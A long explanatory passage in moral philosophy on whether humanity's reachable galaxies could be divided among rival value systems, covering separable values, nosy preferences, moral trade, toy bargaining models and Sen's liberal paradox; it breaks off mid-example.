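# Can the future be divided among rival values? Separable values and preferences about how others live

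## The proposal to divide the future, and the ideas it rests on

Dividing the future is a proposal in moral philosophy for living with deep disagreement about what humanity's descendants should do with the universe. Each ideal would get its own share of the places that humans or their successors may one day settle, and its followers would have full say there. The idea appeared in fiction in the 1990s, and philosophers have since worked out several versions of it.

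Suppose one community wants human life roughly as it is now, with families, work, festivals and old holy places, but without the cruelty and poverty. Another believes that only happiness matters, and that the best use of a planet is to rebuild it into machinery that runs minds in constant bliss ("hedonium"). On a single planet, one of them has to lose. With billions of galaxies available, the first community could keep the Milky Way, which has at least a hundred billion stars, and the second could have everything else.

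Each of these communities has a value system, meaning a set of moral or personal values that ranks possible futures. A family that keeps the Sabbath and would rather live in a town where the shops shut that day has one too. A region is a part of the universe that one community could control, such as a planet, a star system or a galaxy. A division gives each value system its own regions, and the community that holds those values has full say within them, just as neighbours who disagree about lawns can each decide how to keep their own garden.

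Much of the appeal of dividing the future is that nobody has to win the argument over values, and there is little reason to expect that anybody will. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people would probably not come to share one view even after vast amounts of reflection, with advice from AI systems wiser than any human, because they would start from different places and reflect in different ways. Even two people who both ended up as classical utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the most total happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are the happiest and which kinds of brain produce them with the fewest resources.

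### How much there is to divide

The proposal also appeals because there is so much to divide. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calculates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within that distance, which he rounds to 20 billion because the estimates are uncertain. These galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and make up the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach and use. They are less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe.

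Twenty billion galaxies is an upper limit. The volume within reach grows with the cube of a ship's speed, so ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or some 20 million. That hardly weakens the case for division, since the Milky Way would still be only one galaxy in 20 million. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, but a delay of a million years would reduce the total by only about 0.02%, so people could take a very long time to bargain over a division.

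Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown energy driving the acceleration, stays constant, though he notes that this may be wrong. Since he wrote, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which measures distances to far-off galaxies, has produced evidence that dark energy is changing. According to *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025), a review of rivals to the standard cosmological model, this evidence exceeds three standard deviations when combined with other measurements. Physicists take a result of that strength seriously but do not yet treat it as a discovery. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, Catherine Heymans, as "very convinced" that the expansion may differ from what theory predicts, and mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will one day reverse.

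If dark energy varies a little and the acceleration continues, Ord's picture remains roughly right. If the acceleration stops for good, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears, though in a large enough universe other civilisations would eventually block our expansion. Only a collapse would seriously undermine the proposal, since it would end every region at once. Otherwise, the proposal requires one galaxy to be a trivial share of the whole, which is true on all of these figures.

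### Who would get what

The published proposals agree on the outline. Ordinary human life keeps the neighbourhood of Earth, and more demanding ideals get the distance.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, begin by imagining a genie that can rearrange all reachable matter within the laws of physics but cannot do moral reasoning. It grants one wish. They suggest using it to preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other life from Earth, and to "radically optimise" the rest, which means rebuilding it to yield as much as possible of whatever has the most moral value. They credit a closely related earlier proposal to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 favoured turning almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium while keeping the Milky Way for humans. For people who cannot agree on what to optimise, they also sketch a version that cuts the outer cosmos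 like a pie, with one slice for each set of moral values, though the slices need not be equal. Baum (2026) has since published the proposal in the journal *Futures*, and describes it as a sketch.

The Forethought essay reaches a similar division through trade. In its example, most people hold common-sense moral views, and a small group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, the minority fills all the other reachable galaxies with a utilitarian one, and each side gets a future very close to the best it could imagine. The minority can get nearly all the stars despite being much smaller, because the majority has little use for stars beyond the Milky Way.

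The fullest treatment is the October 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia*, which arranges the cosmos in shells around Earth. The innermost shell is the present world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out come much longer lives, then redesigned bodies, then simulated worlds, and finally matter arranged for some ideal that present-day people might not understand. The essay separates "mundane" values, such as raising children or having the respect of friends, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values can be satisfied at a human scale and concern the here and now. Exotic values are satisfied in proportion to the resources devoted to them, and can be satisfied just as well a billion years from now. If mundane values get 1% of the cosmos and exotic values 99%, the essay argues, each is about 99% satisfied. *Stratified Utopia* finds something troubling in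 one side taking 99% of the stars, but holds that the number of stars is a poor measure of fairness when the other side barely wants them.

The essay includes a small model of the bargain. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values and *y* the share of distant resources. Mundane values score the outcome at 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*), and exotic values score it at *x* + 100*y*, so the mundane side cares a hundred times more about nearby resources and the exotic side a hundred times more about distant ones. If they split everything evenly, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant, each scores 100. Two standard theories of bargaining select the second arrangement. The essay predicts that a market would produce it too, and that even a war would, since each side would spend its strength on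 what it wanted most. The claim about war is hard to believe, and one reader replied that an actual war would more likely end with the winner taking everything. In any case, the essay puts the chance of this outcome at only about 5%, by multiplying rough guesses for four conditions.

### How far each proposal assumes that people care

The model also assumes that each side's score depends only on how much it holds, not on what the other side does with the rest. If the mundane side does mind, we can subtract *c* times *y* from its score, where *y* is the share of distant resources that go to a use it finds repugnant. The even split then gives it 50.5 − *c*/2, and the near-and-far arrangement gives it 100 − *c*, so its gain from the swap falls from 49.5 to 49.5 − *c*/2. The gain reaches zero when *c* is 99, which means the mundane side minds the repugnant use of the distant galaxies about as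 much as it values its own home.

The utopia in the Milky Way needs the same assumption. The common-sense majority must be content with one galaxy and untroubled by billions of others full of strange beings. The utilitarians care about every galaxy and would rather convert the Milky Way too, but they can accept the deal because they lose only one part in 20 billion. People who care about the whole universe can therefore accept a division, as long as what happens in each place counts on its own and the other side's regions are merely less good than they might be.

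People who are content with little may not stay that way either. The Forethought essay says that people who become enormously rich might start to want galaxies for their own sake, as collectors' items, or might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. The second wish depends on what the rival has, so no allocation can satisfy it for both sides. The essay also says that large gains are unlikely between two value systems that both want as much as possible of everything. People with similar values can have the least to offer each other. For example, two people who value worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

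Baum and Owe do consider people who care about the whole cosmos. Some environmental philosophers hold that natural processes have value even where nothing lives, and that civilisation should leave other worlds roughly as they are. Dividing the future does these people very little good, since it preserves the surroundings of Earth and gives up nearly everything else. Baum and Owe reply that this view is probably mistaken, because Earth is clearly worth more than a dead planet, so turning dead planets into something better is clearly good. They may be right, but division was supposed to make it unnecessary to win this argument.

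In the comments on *Stratified Utopia*, the same reader objected that some people find each other's utopias intolerable. The author replied that value systems that make a universal demand on the region around Earth, such as that no suffering exist there, seem rare, and acknowledged having no good answer for them. The essay offers no survey or experiment to support the claim that they are rare.

### What a border can stop

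The street of gardens shows two different problems that can arise between neighbours. Bindweed that creeps under the fence is a spillover, a physical effect of one region on another. A man who objects to plastic grass behind a high wall three doors down has a nosy preference, a preference about what others do or are within their own domain, apart from any physical effect on him. (Philosophers and economists also call such preferences "external" or "meddlesome".) The gardener who cares only about her own roses has a self-regarding value system, which ranks futures only by what happens in her own regions.

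Spillovers are a practical problem that borders and defence can deal with. On the cosmic scale they would include invasion, and perhaps persuasion. *Stratified Utopia* proposes "firewalls" that stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones, so that nobody outside can shift people's values with offers or arguments. It also suggests that a galaxy may be much easier to defend than to capture, though it gives only a 30% chance that the arrangement would last once in place. In the very long run the expansion of space would help. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years it will have cut off our Local Group, a cluster of 55 galaxies, from everything outside it, and that other groups will be cut off at around the same time. Wars, ideologies and disasters could then no longer spread from one group to another, and Ord suggests that each might have much more liberty in how it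 runs itself.

None of this helps the man who objects to the plastic grass, because the grass would still be there behind a higher wall. A firewall might spare the first of our two communities some distress by keeping its members from ever hearing about the bliss machines, but they object to the machines themselves, which would still exist. The word "nosy" misleadingly makes these preferences sound petty, when the definition above also covers the wish that no child be tortured in any galaxy.

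Such preferences do not always prevent agreement. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and does not think that animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the same cause if he gives up meat. This is moral trade, an exchange between parties with different values who each think that it makes the world better. It also satisfies the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is the better social choice.

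Ord contrasts moral trade with two children who swap packed lunches because each prefers the other's. Dividing the future between people who do not care how the others live would be the same kind of exchange on a much larger scale. Victoria's position is harder because she cares about what Paul eats, so she had to find something he wanted more than meat. The deal worked because meat was only a small convenience to Paul, and because Victoria was content to reduce suffering when she could not end it. Neither condition holds for everyone. The question is then which value systems would make a division of the future acceptable, and how much would be lost by the standards of each.

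## A test for any value system: does it care about other regions, and does each region count on its own?

Whether people could accept a division of the future depends largely on whether they care what happens in other regions, and on whether each region counts on its own, so that their view of the best use for one place stays the same whatever happens elsewhere. A total utilitarian cares about every galaxy but counts each one on its own, so she loses only a small part of what she values by giving up the Milky Way. The two features are easy to confuse because a simpler case, such as a gardener who cares only about her own roses, seems to settle both at once.

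### Caring about a region and counting it separately

Suppose the universe has *n* regions, and write *x*₁ for what happens in region 1, *x*₂ for what happens in region 2, and so on. A value system is separable if its ranking of what might happen in any one region never depends on what happens in the others. It is additively separable if its value for the whole future is a sum of scores, one for each region:

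*V* = *v*₁(*x*₁) + *v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

A community that cares only about its own land gives each region outside its borders the same score whatever happens there, so those regions don't affect its comparisons. A total utilitarian scores every region by the total happiness in it.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, use a formula of the same kind for people instead of regions: put each person's wellbeing through some function, then add up the results. Total utilitarianism leaves each person's wellbeing as it is. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to helping the worst off, bends the scale so that a gain counts for more lower down. Average utilitarianism, on which the best world has the highest average wellbeing, does not fit the formula, and Tarsney and Thomas class it as non-additive. (They also define separability for populations, as a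 condition on adding the same people to two different worlds.)

A value system can be separable without being additive, though examples are unusual. A faith might put its holy planet absolutely first and consider other regions only to break ties. How it ranks outcomes in one region never depends on what happens in the others. But no gain elsewhere makes up for even the slightest harm to the planet, so if the planet's condition can vary by ever smaller degrees, no sum of ordinary numbers can represent the faith's ranking.

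Crossing the two features gives four kinds of value system.

| | Each region counts on its own | The value of one region depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Holders care about all regions** | Total utilitarianism | A zero-tolerance value; average utilitarianism |
| **Holders care only about their own regions** | A community that cares only for its own land | A community that wants variety among its own regions |

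The community that cares only for its own land is the easy case. Pelc gives a small-scale example in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, in which a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that one works at Christmas and the other on the Sabbath. Each thinks it morally important to keep certain days holy, but neither minds what the other does on those days. Pelc calls such values "parochial", as opposed to "universalist", and notes that both colleagues are better off because they differ. He argues that people with universalist values would be best off if everybody agreed with them, and that trade can only make up part of what they lose through disagreement.

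A community that wants variety is nearly as easy to accommodate. Say it wants its planets to include a desert, an ocean and a great city. Its regions do not count separately, because whether it wants another ocean planet depends on whether it already has one. Losing one of three ocean planets would matter little to it, but losing its only one would matter a great deal. It doesn't mind what others do with their planets, though, so a division suits it well as long as the bargainers allocate its regions as a set.

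The problem cases are in the top right of the table. One example is a community whose only demand is that nobody keeps slaves anywhere. While every region complies, meeting the demand depends on each of them. Once a single distant region keeps slaves, the demand has failed, and by that standard it no longer matters what the other regions do. Similarly, someone who wants the highest average wellbeing cannot judge a new region without knowing about all the others. If its people score 5, the region raises the average when people elsewhere score 3 and lowers it when they score 8.

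Universe-wide values differ from ordinary pollution because their reach doesn't depend on distance. A person with such a value minds a slave planet ten billion light years away exactly as much as one next door, and each new region may give her something else to mind. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that harmful side effects will overwhelm markets in a very large civilisation, because such effects almost never reach everyone everywhere. The risk of a car crash, for example, falls on people near the road. This is a good point about ordinary spillovers, but it doesn't apply to universe-wide values.

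People can also move from one part of the table to another. Pelc imagines Norwegians who at first care only about labour standards in Norway and happily buy cheap goods from Brazil. As they get richer, they start to care about Brazilian workers too. In the same way, people could come to object to a division that everyone accepted at the start.

### A toy model with 100 regions

A small model illustrates how much value systems can care about each other's regions before dividing the future among them stops working. Its numbers are not estimates about real people.

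Suppose a universe has 100 equal regions and two communities, A and B. To A, a region under its own way of life is worth 1, an empty region 0, and a region under B's way of life −*a*, where *a* measures A's aversion to B's way of life. If *a* is 0.5, two of B's regions cancel out one of A's. B's aversion to A's way of life is *b*. Both value systems are additively separable, and both communities care about all 100 regions.

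If A holds a share *s* of the regions and B holds the rest, A scores the result at

100 × [*s* − *a*(1 − *s*)]

An empty universe scores 0, so A prefers the division if *s* − *a* + *as* is above zero, which means that *s* must be greater than *a*/(1 + *a*). By the same reasoning B needs a share greater than *b*/(1 + *b*). There is enough to go round only if the two minimum shares add up to less than the whole:

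*a*/(1 + *a*) + *b*/(1 + *b*) < 1

Multiplying both sides by (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) gives *a* + *b* + 2*ab* < 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*, which reduces to *ab* < 1.

A needs more than *a* regions of its own for each one that B holds, and B needs more than *b* regions of its own for each one that A holds. Both needs can be met only if *a* times *b* is less than 1. Leaving some regions empty does not change this, because both needs depend only on the ratio of A's regions to B's.

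| Aversions | Share each community needs | Score of an even split, to each | Divisions that both prefer to an empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 0.5 | More than a third | 25 | Any that gives each at least 34 regions |
| *a* = *b* = 1 | More than half | 0 | None |
| *a* = *b* = 3 | More than three quarters | −100 | None |

The aversions need not be equal. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.2, their product is 0.6, so some division works. A needs more than 75 of the 100 regions and B needs at least 17, so A can have anything from 76 to 83. With 80 regions for A and 20 for B, A scores 20 and B scores 4. The less tolerant community will accept a division only if it gets most of the universe, which gives each community a reason to exaggerate its aversion.

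The limit on aversion gets stricter as communities are added. If *n* communities all have the same aversion *a* to each of the others, the same steps show that *a* must be less than 1/(*n* − 1). For eleven communities, that means less than 0.1. This is a problem for a proposal whose appeal was that it could accommodate many ideals.

Someone can also care about other regions because she values what happens there. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a little, such as happy civilisations. Each values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times more than a galaxy of the shared good. If they don't coordinate, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to produce the shared good, there are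 a million galaxies of it, which each person values a thousand times as much as her one galaxy of simulations. So a strict division, in which owners never coordinate, could leave everyone with far less of what they value. Forethought expects that most people's values won't be directly opposed, though this is a judgement. If it is right, many of the aversions in the toy model would be zero or negative.

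### Division compared with winner takes all

Hardly anyone is proposing an empty universe. The more serious alternative to division is a contest in which one side ends up with everything.

Suppose first that the contest uses up no resources and that A wins it with probability *s*. If A wins, it has 100 regions worth 1 each. If it loses, it faces 100 regions worth −*a* each. Its expected value is 100 × [*s* − *a*(1 − *s*)], the same as it gets from a guaranteed share *s*. A community whose value grows linearly with the number of regions is therefore indifferent between a sure share and the same chance of everything. Tomasik (2013) makes this point in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* about two imaginary factions, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples.

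The size of *a* does not affect the comparison. When both aversions are 3, each community scores an even division at −100, and a coin toss for the whole universe also averages −100. Even intense disgust gives neither community a reason to prefer a fight, provided that the disgust adds up region by region.

By contrast, a community with a zero-tolerance value scores the future at 1 if the forbidden thing happens nowhere and at 0 if it happens anywhere. Controlling 99 of the 100 regions is worth 0 to it if the forbidden thing happens in the last one, while a one-in-a-million chance of controlling all 100 has an expected value of one millionth. So the community prefers any chance of controlling everything, however small, to a guaranteed smaller share that leaves the forbidden thing happening elsewhere.

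Values with increasing returns lie between these two cases. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A guaranteed half of all matter would give her a quarter of the greatest possible value. A 50% chance of getting all matter would give her half the greatest possible value on average, so she would rather gamble. Tomasik suspects such people are rare but says we should be cautious about the possibility.

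### Satiable values, differing tastes and the cost of fighting

For communities in the straight-line case, settling and gambling are tied, so anything that favours a settlement can make it the better choice. One such factor is that people can get enough of many of the things they want. Suppose A gets its full 100 points from ten regions and loses half a point for each region B holds. B gets one point for each region it holds and does not care how A lives. If A takes ten regions and B takes 90, A scores 100 − 45 = 55 and B scores 90. If they toss a coin for all 100 regions, A averages 25 and B averages 50. Tomasik compares such a settlement to insurance. An egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself gets nearly everything she wants from a small guaranteed share, and would be foolish to bet it on winning the rest.

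The people in A may also be insensitive to the quantity of what they dislike. The first galaxy of bliss machines may upset them about as much as a billion would. Suppose that B's way of life costs A a fixed 60 points if it exists anywhere, however widespread it is. The settlement then scores 40 and the coin toss averages 20, so A still prefers to settle. At a fixed cost of 100 points A is indifferent between the two, and above that it prefers the coin toss. So when the odds are even, a community with satiable values prefers division unless it minds the mere existence of the rival way of life more than it values everything it wants for itself.

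Enormous wealth may still give people unlimited wants. Forethought argues that people whose wants stay limited will trade distant galaxies for security at home, so most resources may go to those whose wants are unlimited. Today's billionaires do not behave as if they were running out of uses for money. Forethought earlier estimated that they give away about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. They may simply like saving or control, but neither motive suggests that they would be content with a single galaxy.

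Differences in taste also help, even when neither community is satiable. In Tomasik's example, one faction needs planets for their iron and another needs stars for their energy, so they can trade. In the toy model, suppose 50 regions are rich in planets and 50 are rich in stars. A values each of its planet-rich regions at 1.5 points and each of its star-rich regions at 0.5, and B does the reverse. If each takes half of both kinds, each gets 50 points from its own regions. If each takes the kind it prefers, each gets 75. Even with aversions of 1 on both sides, which previously ruled out any worthwhile division, each community is then 25 points better off than with an empty universe.

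Rivals sometimes value different things within the subject they dispute. Tomasik describes deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. If they fight on equal terms, each can expect 50 points out of 100. But the ecologists care most about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects that no large animal depends on, and keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that each side would give this outcome about 60 points. The two sides would share every region instead of dividing the regions between them, which may often be better for people who care what happens everywhere.

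In the toy model, whether the damage from a war favours a settlement depends on the aversions. Suppose that a war leaves a fifth of the regions empty and that each side is equally likely to win. With aversions of 0.5, each side averages 20 points from war and gets 25 from an even division, so both prefer peace. With aversions of 3, war averages −80 and division gives −100, so both would choose war, because every ruined region is one fewer in which the rival can live as it likes. Real wars also kill people, and most communities would count those deaths as bad in themselves, which weighs against fighting at any level of aversion. Even so, two communities may still prefer wrecking part of a large universe to sharing it.

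The same reversal affects a promising argument by Goldstein and Salib. They dispute the claim that two communities with unlimited wants have nothing to offer each other, which they say treats the total as fixed when specialisation and invention can enlarge it. One civilisation might study propulsion while another studies how to turn matter into computers, and both would gain because more of the universe slips out of reach every year. That yearly loss is trivial on Ord's figures, but better propulsion could matter far more, since doubling a ship's average speed would bring about eight times as many galaxies within reach. So the gains from cooperation might be very large. But suppose that cooperation raises the number of regions from 100 to 120. The value of an even split then rises from 25 to 30 for communities with aversions of 0.5, and falls from −100 to −120 for communities with aversions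 of 3.

All of this assumes that a guaranteed share would be honoured. Tomasik doubts that distant regions could check on one another. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, is 110 million light years across, so each round of talks at a congress in its centre would take about 110 million years. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave.

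### Status, complicity and universal faith

Some values are hard to place in the table because they concern something other than the contents of regions.

People who want to outrank a rival care about how their regions compare with the rival's. If A scores the future by its own holdings minus B's, its aversion is exactly 1. If B does the same, *ab* equals 1 and every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. If all that matters is who has more of 100 regions, the 51st region A gets decides the outcome and the 80th adds nothing, so the regions no longer count separately. The winner also needs the loser to stay around, unlike the man who hates plastic grass.

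*Stratified Utopia* gives two reasons not to worry about competition for status. People display wealth by owning expensive things, and distant galaxies would be cheap, so rivals would have little reason to grab them. Also, a race for rank uses up resources without changing who is ahead, so both sides have a reason to agree to stop. The argument about price seems to me to move the problem to the regions near Earth, which are expensive and which ordinary communities most want to keep.

 

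*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that greater wealth for everyone makes a low rank somewhat easier to bear, but that a desire for power over other people remains a problem however much there is to share. Communities can also judge themselves by different standards. If A prizes its music and B prizes its learning, each can believe that it leads. Within a region, people can compete with each other without affecting anybody outside.

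Complicity is even harder to fit into this test. Suppose a community that hates slavery can either sign a treaty that gives slaveholders 40 regions or refuse, in which case the slaveholders will seize 60. If the community cares only about how much slavery there is, it should sign. But many people would refuse because they do not want to be the ones who handed over the 40. No score for regions can express this, since two futures with identical regions may differ only in who agreed to what. Pelc mentions in a footnote the related idea that people may draw moral satisfaction from how much their own actions have improved the world, as opposed to how good the world is.

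We can tell the two motives apart by asking what would end the objection. Some Norwegian shoppers might be content once their own shops stopped selling goods made under poor conditions, while others would be content only when the conditions improved. A division does nothing for the second group, but it can do a lot for the first, who want to avoid taking part in what they object to. It can let them refuse to trade with regions they abhor, and it can leave the drawing of borders to a court or a lottery so that they don't have to agree to give up any region themselves.

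Some people who want everyone to share their faith want others to adopt it freely, while others would impose it by force, and the two groups lead to opposite views of winner takes all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called people who want others to adopt their way of life freely missionaries, and those who would force them to imperialists. He proposed a minimal state in which people could form whatever communities they liked. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, argues that this arrangement has room even for imperialists, who can run their own community on their own principles as long as they leave other people alone, but cannot have the surrounding world they want. Bader holds that preferences about one's own community are the only broad class that everybody could in principle satisfy at once, since satisfying one person's preferences about others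 rules out satisfying many other people's.

An imperialist may be tempted to gamble for the whole universe because he gains from conquest, but a missionary gains nothing from it because she sees forced conversions as worthless. Although she wants everyone in the universe to believe, she would be better off with a division, provided that she can travel and preach. *Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls against outside ideas, which would take away her only legitimate way to win converts.

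## The liberal paradox: how a preference about another's private life collides with unanimity

In the toy model with 100 regions, two communities that strongly dislike each other's way of life both prefer an empty universe to an even division in which each controls half. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that the same problem can arise between two people, without scores or territory. When each has the final say over one private matter, respecting both choices can lead to an outcome that both like less than another they could have had. This result is called the liberal paradox.

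Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, aimed the proof at his fellow economists, nearly all of whom were "Paretians", meaning that they accepted the Pareto principle. According to *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025), it has been a dominant principle in economics for about a hundred years, and results showing that it conflicts with other values began to appear only in the 1960s.

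### Four conditions

Sen worked in social choice theory, which studies rules for turning many people's rankings into one ranking for society. The options are complete descriptions of society, down to the colour of each person's walls and whether each person sleeps on their back or their belly. Everybody ranks all of them, including pairs that differ only in the colour of somebody else's walls, so the rankings can include nosy preferences.

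Geist (2009) states the conditions formally in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a lecture named after Sen's article. Here *x* >₁ *y* means that person 1 strictly prefers *x* to *y*, and *x* > *y* means that society ranks *x* above *y*.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives an answer whatever rankings people have | The rule covers every possible list of rankings (>₁, >₂, …, >ₙ) |
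| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, society ranks *x* above *y* | If *x* >ᵢ *y* for every person *i*, then *x* > *y* |
| Minimal liberalism | At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options, so that society ranks the pair as they do | For some person *i* and pair (*x*, *y*): if *x* >ᵢ *y* then *x* > *y*, and if *y* >ᵢ *x* then *y* > *x*. The same holds for another person *j* and a pair (*z*, *w*) |
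| No cycles | Society never ranks options in a circle | There is no chain *x*₁ > *x*₂ > … > *x*ₖ > *x*₁ |

These conditions are weak. A society would satisfy minimal liberalism even if only two people had private rights, each over a single pair of options. The ban on cycles ensures only that every finite list contains at least one option that nothing else on the list beats. This is weaker than the requirement in the economist Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem, where the social ranking had to be a full and consistent ordering.

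Sen's formal condition doesn't require the pair of alternatives over which a person is decisive to concern private matters. *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, a comment on Sen's definition, gives the example of a person with the right to decide whether the state executes his neighbour without trial. Sen's logic would apply, but nobody would call that right liberal. This matters for dividing the future, because a community with full say over a star system is decisive about much more than the colour of its walls, and the proof applies to that kind of power too.

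### One book and two readers

Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that a British jury cleared of obscenity in 1960. There are two people, Prude and Lewd, and three options: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

Prude thinks the book indecent and would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, she would rather do it herself. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, explains her reasoning: she would read it in disgust, and it would be worse for somebody to read it and enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy the book and would rather read it than waste it, but he would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it. So they rank the options as follows:

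- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads
- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads

Now apply the conditions. Whether Prude reads the book or leaves it unread is her business, and she would rather leave it, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Whether Lewd reads it or leaves it unread is his business, and he would rather read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle puts those two in that order. Together this gives

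Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads

which is a cycle. If a planner leaves the book unread, she overrides Lewd's right to read it. If she gives it to Lewd, she picks something that both of them like less than giving it to Prude. And if she gives it to Prude, she overrides Prude's right to refuse.

The unanimous step, which seems the least objectionable of the three, consists entirely of Prude's and Lewd's preferences about each other. Prude does not want to read the book, and she prefers reading it to letting Lewd read it only because of what she thinks about Lewd's reading. Lewd gives up the pleasure of reading it for the sake of what reading it does to Prude. Whether such preferences deserve any weight is a separate question. Geist adds that Prude might instead be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading a "dangerous" book. In that case she objects to a spillover,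 and her preference isn't nosy.

Accepting the cycle and settling each pair of options separately doesn't determine what happens to the book when all three are available. Suppose we restate the conditions as limits on that choice, so that society may not choose an option if everyone prefers another available one, or if the person with the right to decide between the two prefers the other. Geist points out that the impossibility then returns in a different form, because the conditions rule out all three options.

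### The general proof

The proof for any two people and any two pairs takes only a few lines. Let person 1 be decisive over *x* and *y*, and person 2 over *z* and *w*, where all four options are different. Since the domain is unrestricted, the rule has to handle these rankings:

- Person 1: *w* >₁ *x* >₁ *y* >₁ *z*
- Person 2: *y* >₂ *z* >₂ *w* >₂ *x*

Person 1's right gives *x* > *y*. Both people prefer *y* to *z*, so *y* > *z*. Person 2's right gives *z* > *w*. Both prefer *w* to *x*, so *w* > *x*. These rankings form the cycle *x* > *y* > *z* > *w* > *x*.

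If the two pairs share an option, three options are enough to produce the conflict. Suppose person 1 is decisive over *x* and *y* and ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, while person 2 is decisive over *z* and *x* and ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. Then *x* > *y* by person 1's right, *y* > *z* by unanimity and *z* > *x* by person 2's right. This is the Chatterley case, with *x* for "nobody reads", *y* for "Prude reads" and *z* for "Lewd reads". If both people are decisive over the same pair and disagree about it, their rights contradict each other directly.

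In a larger society, the proof also needs everybody else to share the unanimous preferences, so one person who doesn't care who reads the book would break the unanimity. But most people who accept the Pareto principle would also accept a version that ignores indifferent people and counts an option as better if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The cycle then returns, however many people are indifferent.

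### The case as a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get shorter sentences if both keep quiet than if both confess. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, credit the economist Ben Fine with noticing in 1975 that Prude and Lewd are in the same position.

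To see this, suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, so each can choose whether to read it regardless of what the other does. This adds a fourth outcome, in which both read it, and we can assume Prude likes that outcome least and Lewd likes it most. In the table, each person's scores run from 3 for their favourite outcome to 0 for their least favourite, with Prude's score first.

| | Lewd leaves the book | Lewd reads |
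|---|---|---|
| **Prude leaves the book** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Prude reads** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If Lewd reads the book, Prude scores 1 by leaving it alone and 0 by reading it. If he doesn't read it, she scores 3 by leaving it alone and 2 by reading it. So she leaves it alone whatever he does. Lewd reads it whatever she does, since he scores 3 instead of 2 if she reads it and 1 instead of 0 if she doesn't. Each uses their right as suits them best, and they end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each if only Prude had read the book.

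The two people in this game make their own choices without any social ranking, so giving up on the ranking does not remove the loss. Some economists have since redefined rights as the freedom to choose among permitted actions, much as players do in a game. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, note that these economists never claimed to have eliminated Sen's problem, and that later work proved several versions of it for rights of this kind.

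People who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can often do better, because each can punish the other for failing to cooperate. Saari and Petron prove that such punishment is always possible in Sen's cases, since anyone whose choice badly affects someone else can also be badly affected in return. Whether the threat works depends on how much people care about later rounds. It might work for Prude and Lewd if they faced the choice over a new novel every month. Communities in distant galaxies would need millions of years to check on each other, so it would work for them only if they hardly discounted the future.

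### Two territories

The same structure can arise in a divided future. Suppose two territories, Vale and Mere, lie in different galaxies. Vale farms animals for meat, and Mere runs bliss machines. Each gains 1 point from its own practice and loses 3 from the other's, so each cares more about what the other does than about what it does itself. If both continue, each scores −2. If both stop, each scores 0. If only one continues, it scores 1 and the other scores −3.

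Each territory does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and both score −2. As a social ranking, this gives a cycle again:

- "Only Vale carries on" ranks above "both stop", because Vale decides what Vale does.
- "Both carry on" ranks above "only Vale carries on", because Mere decides what Mere does.
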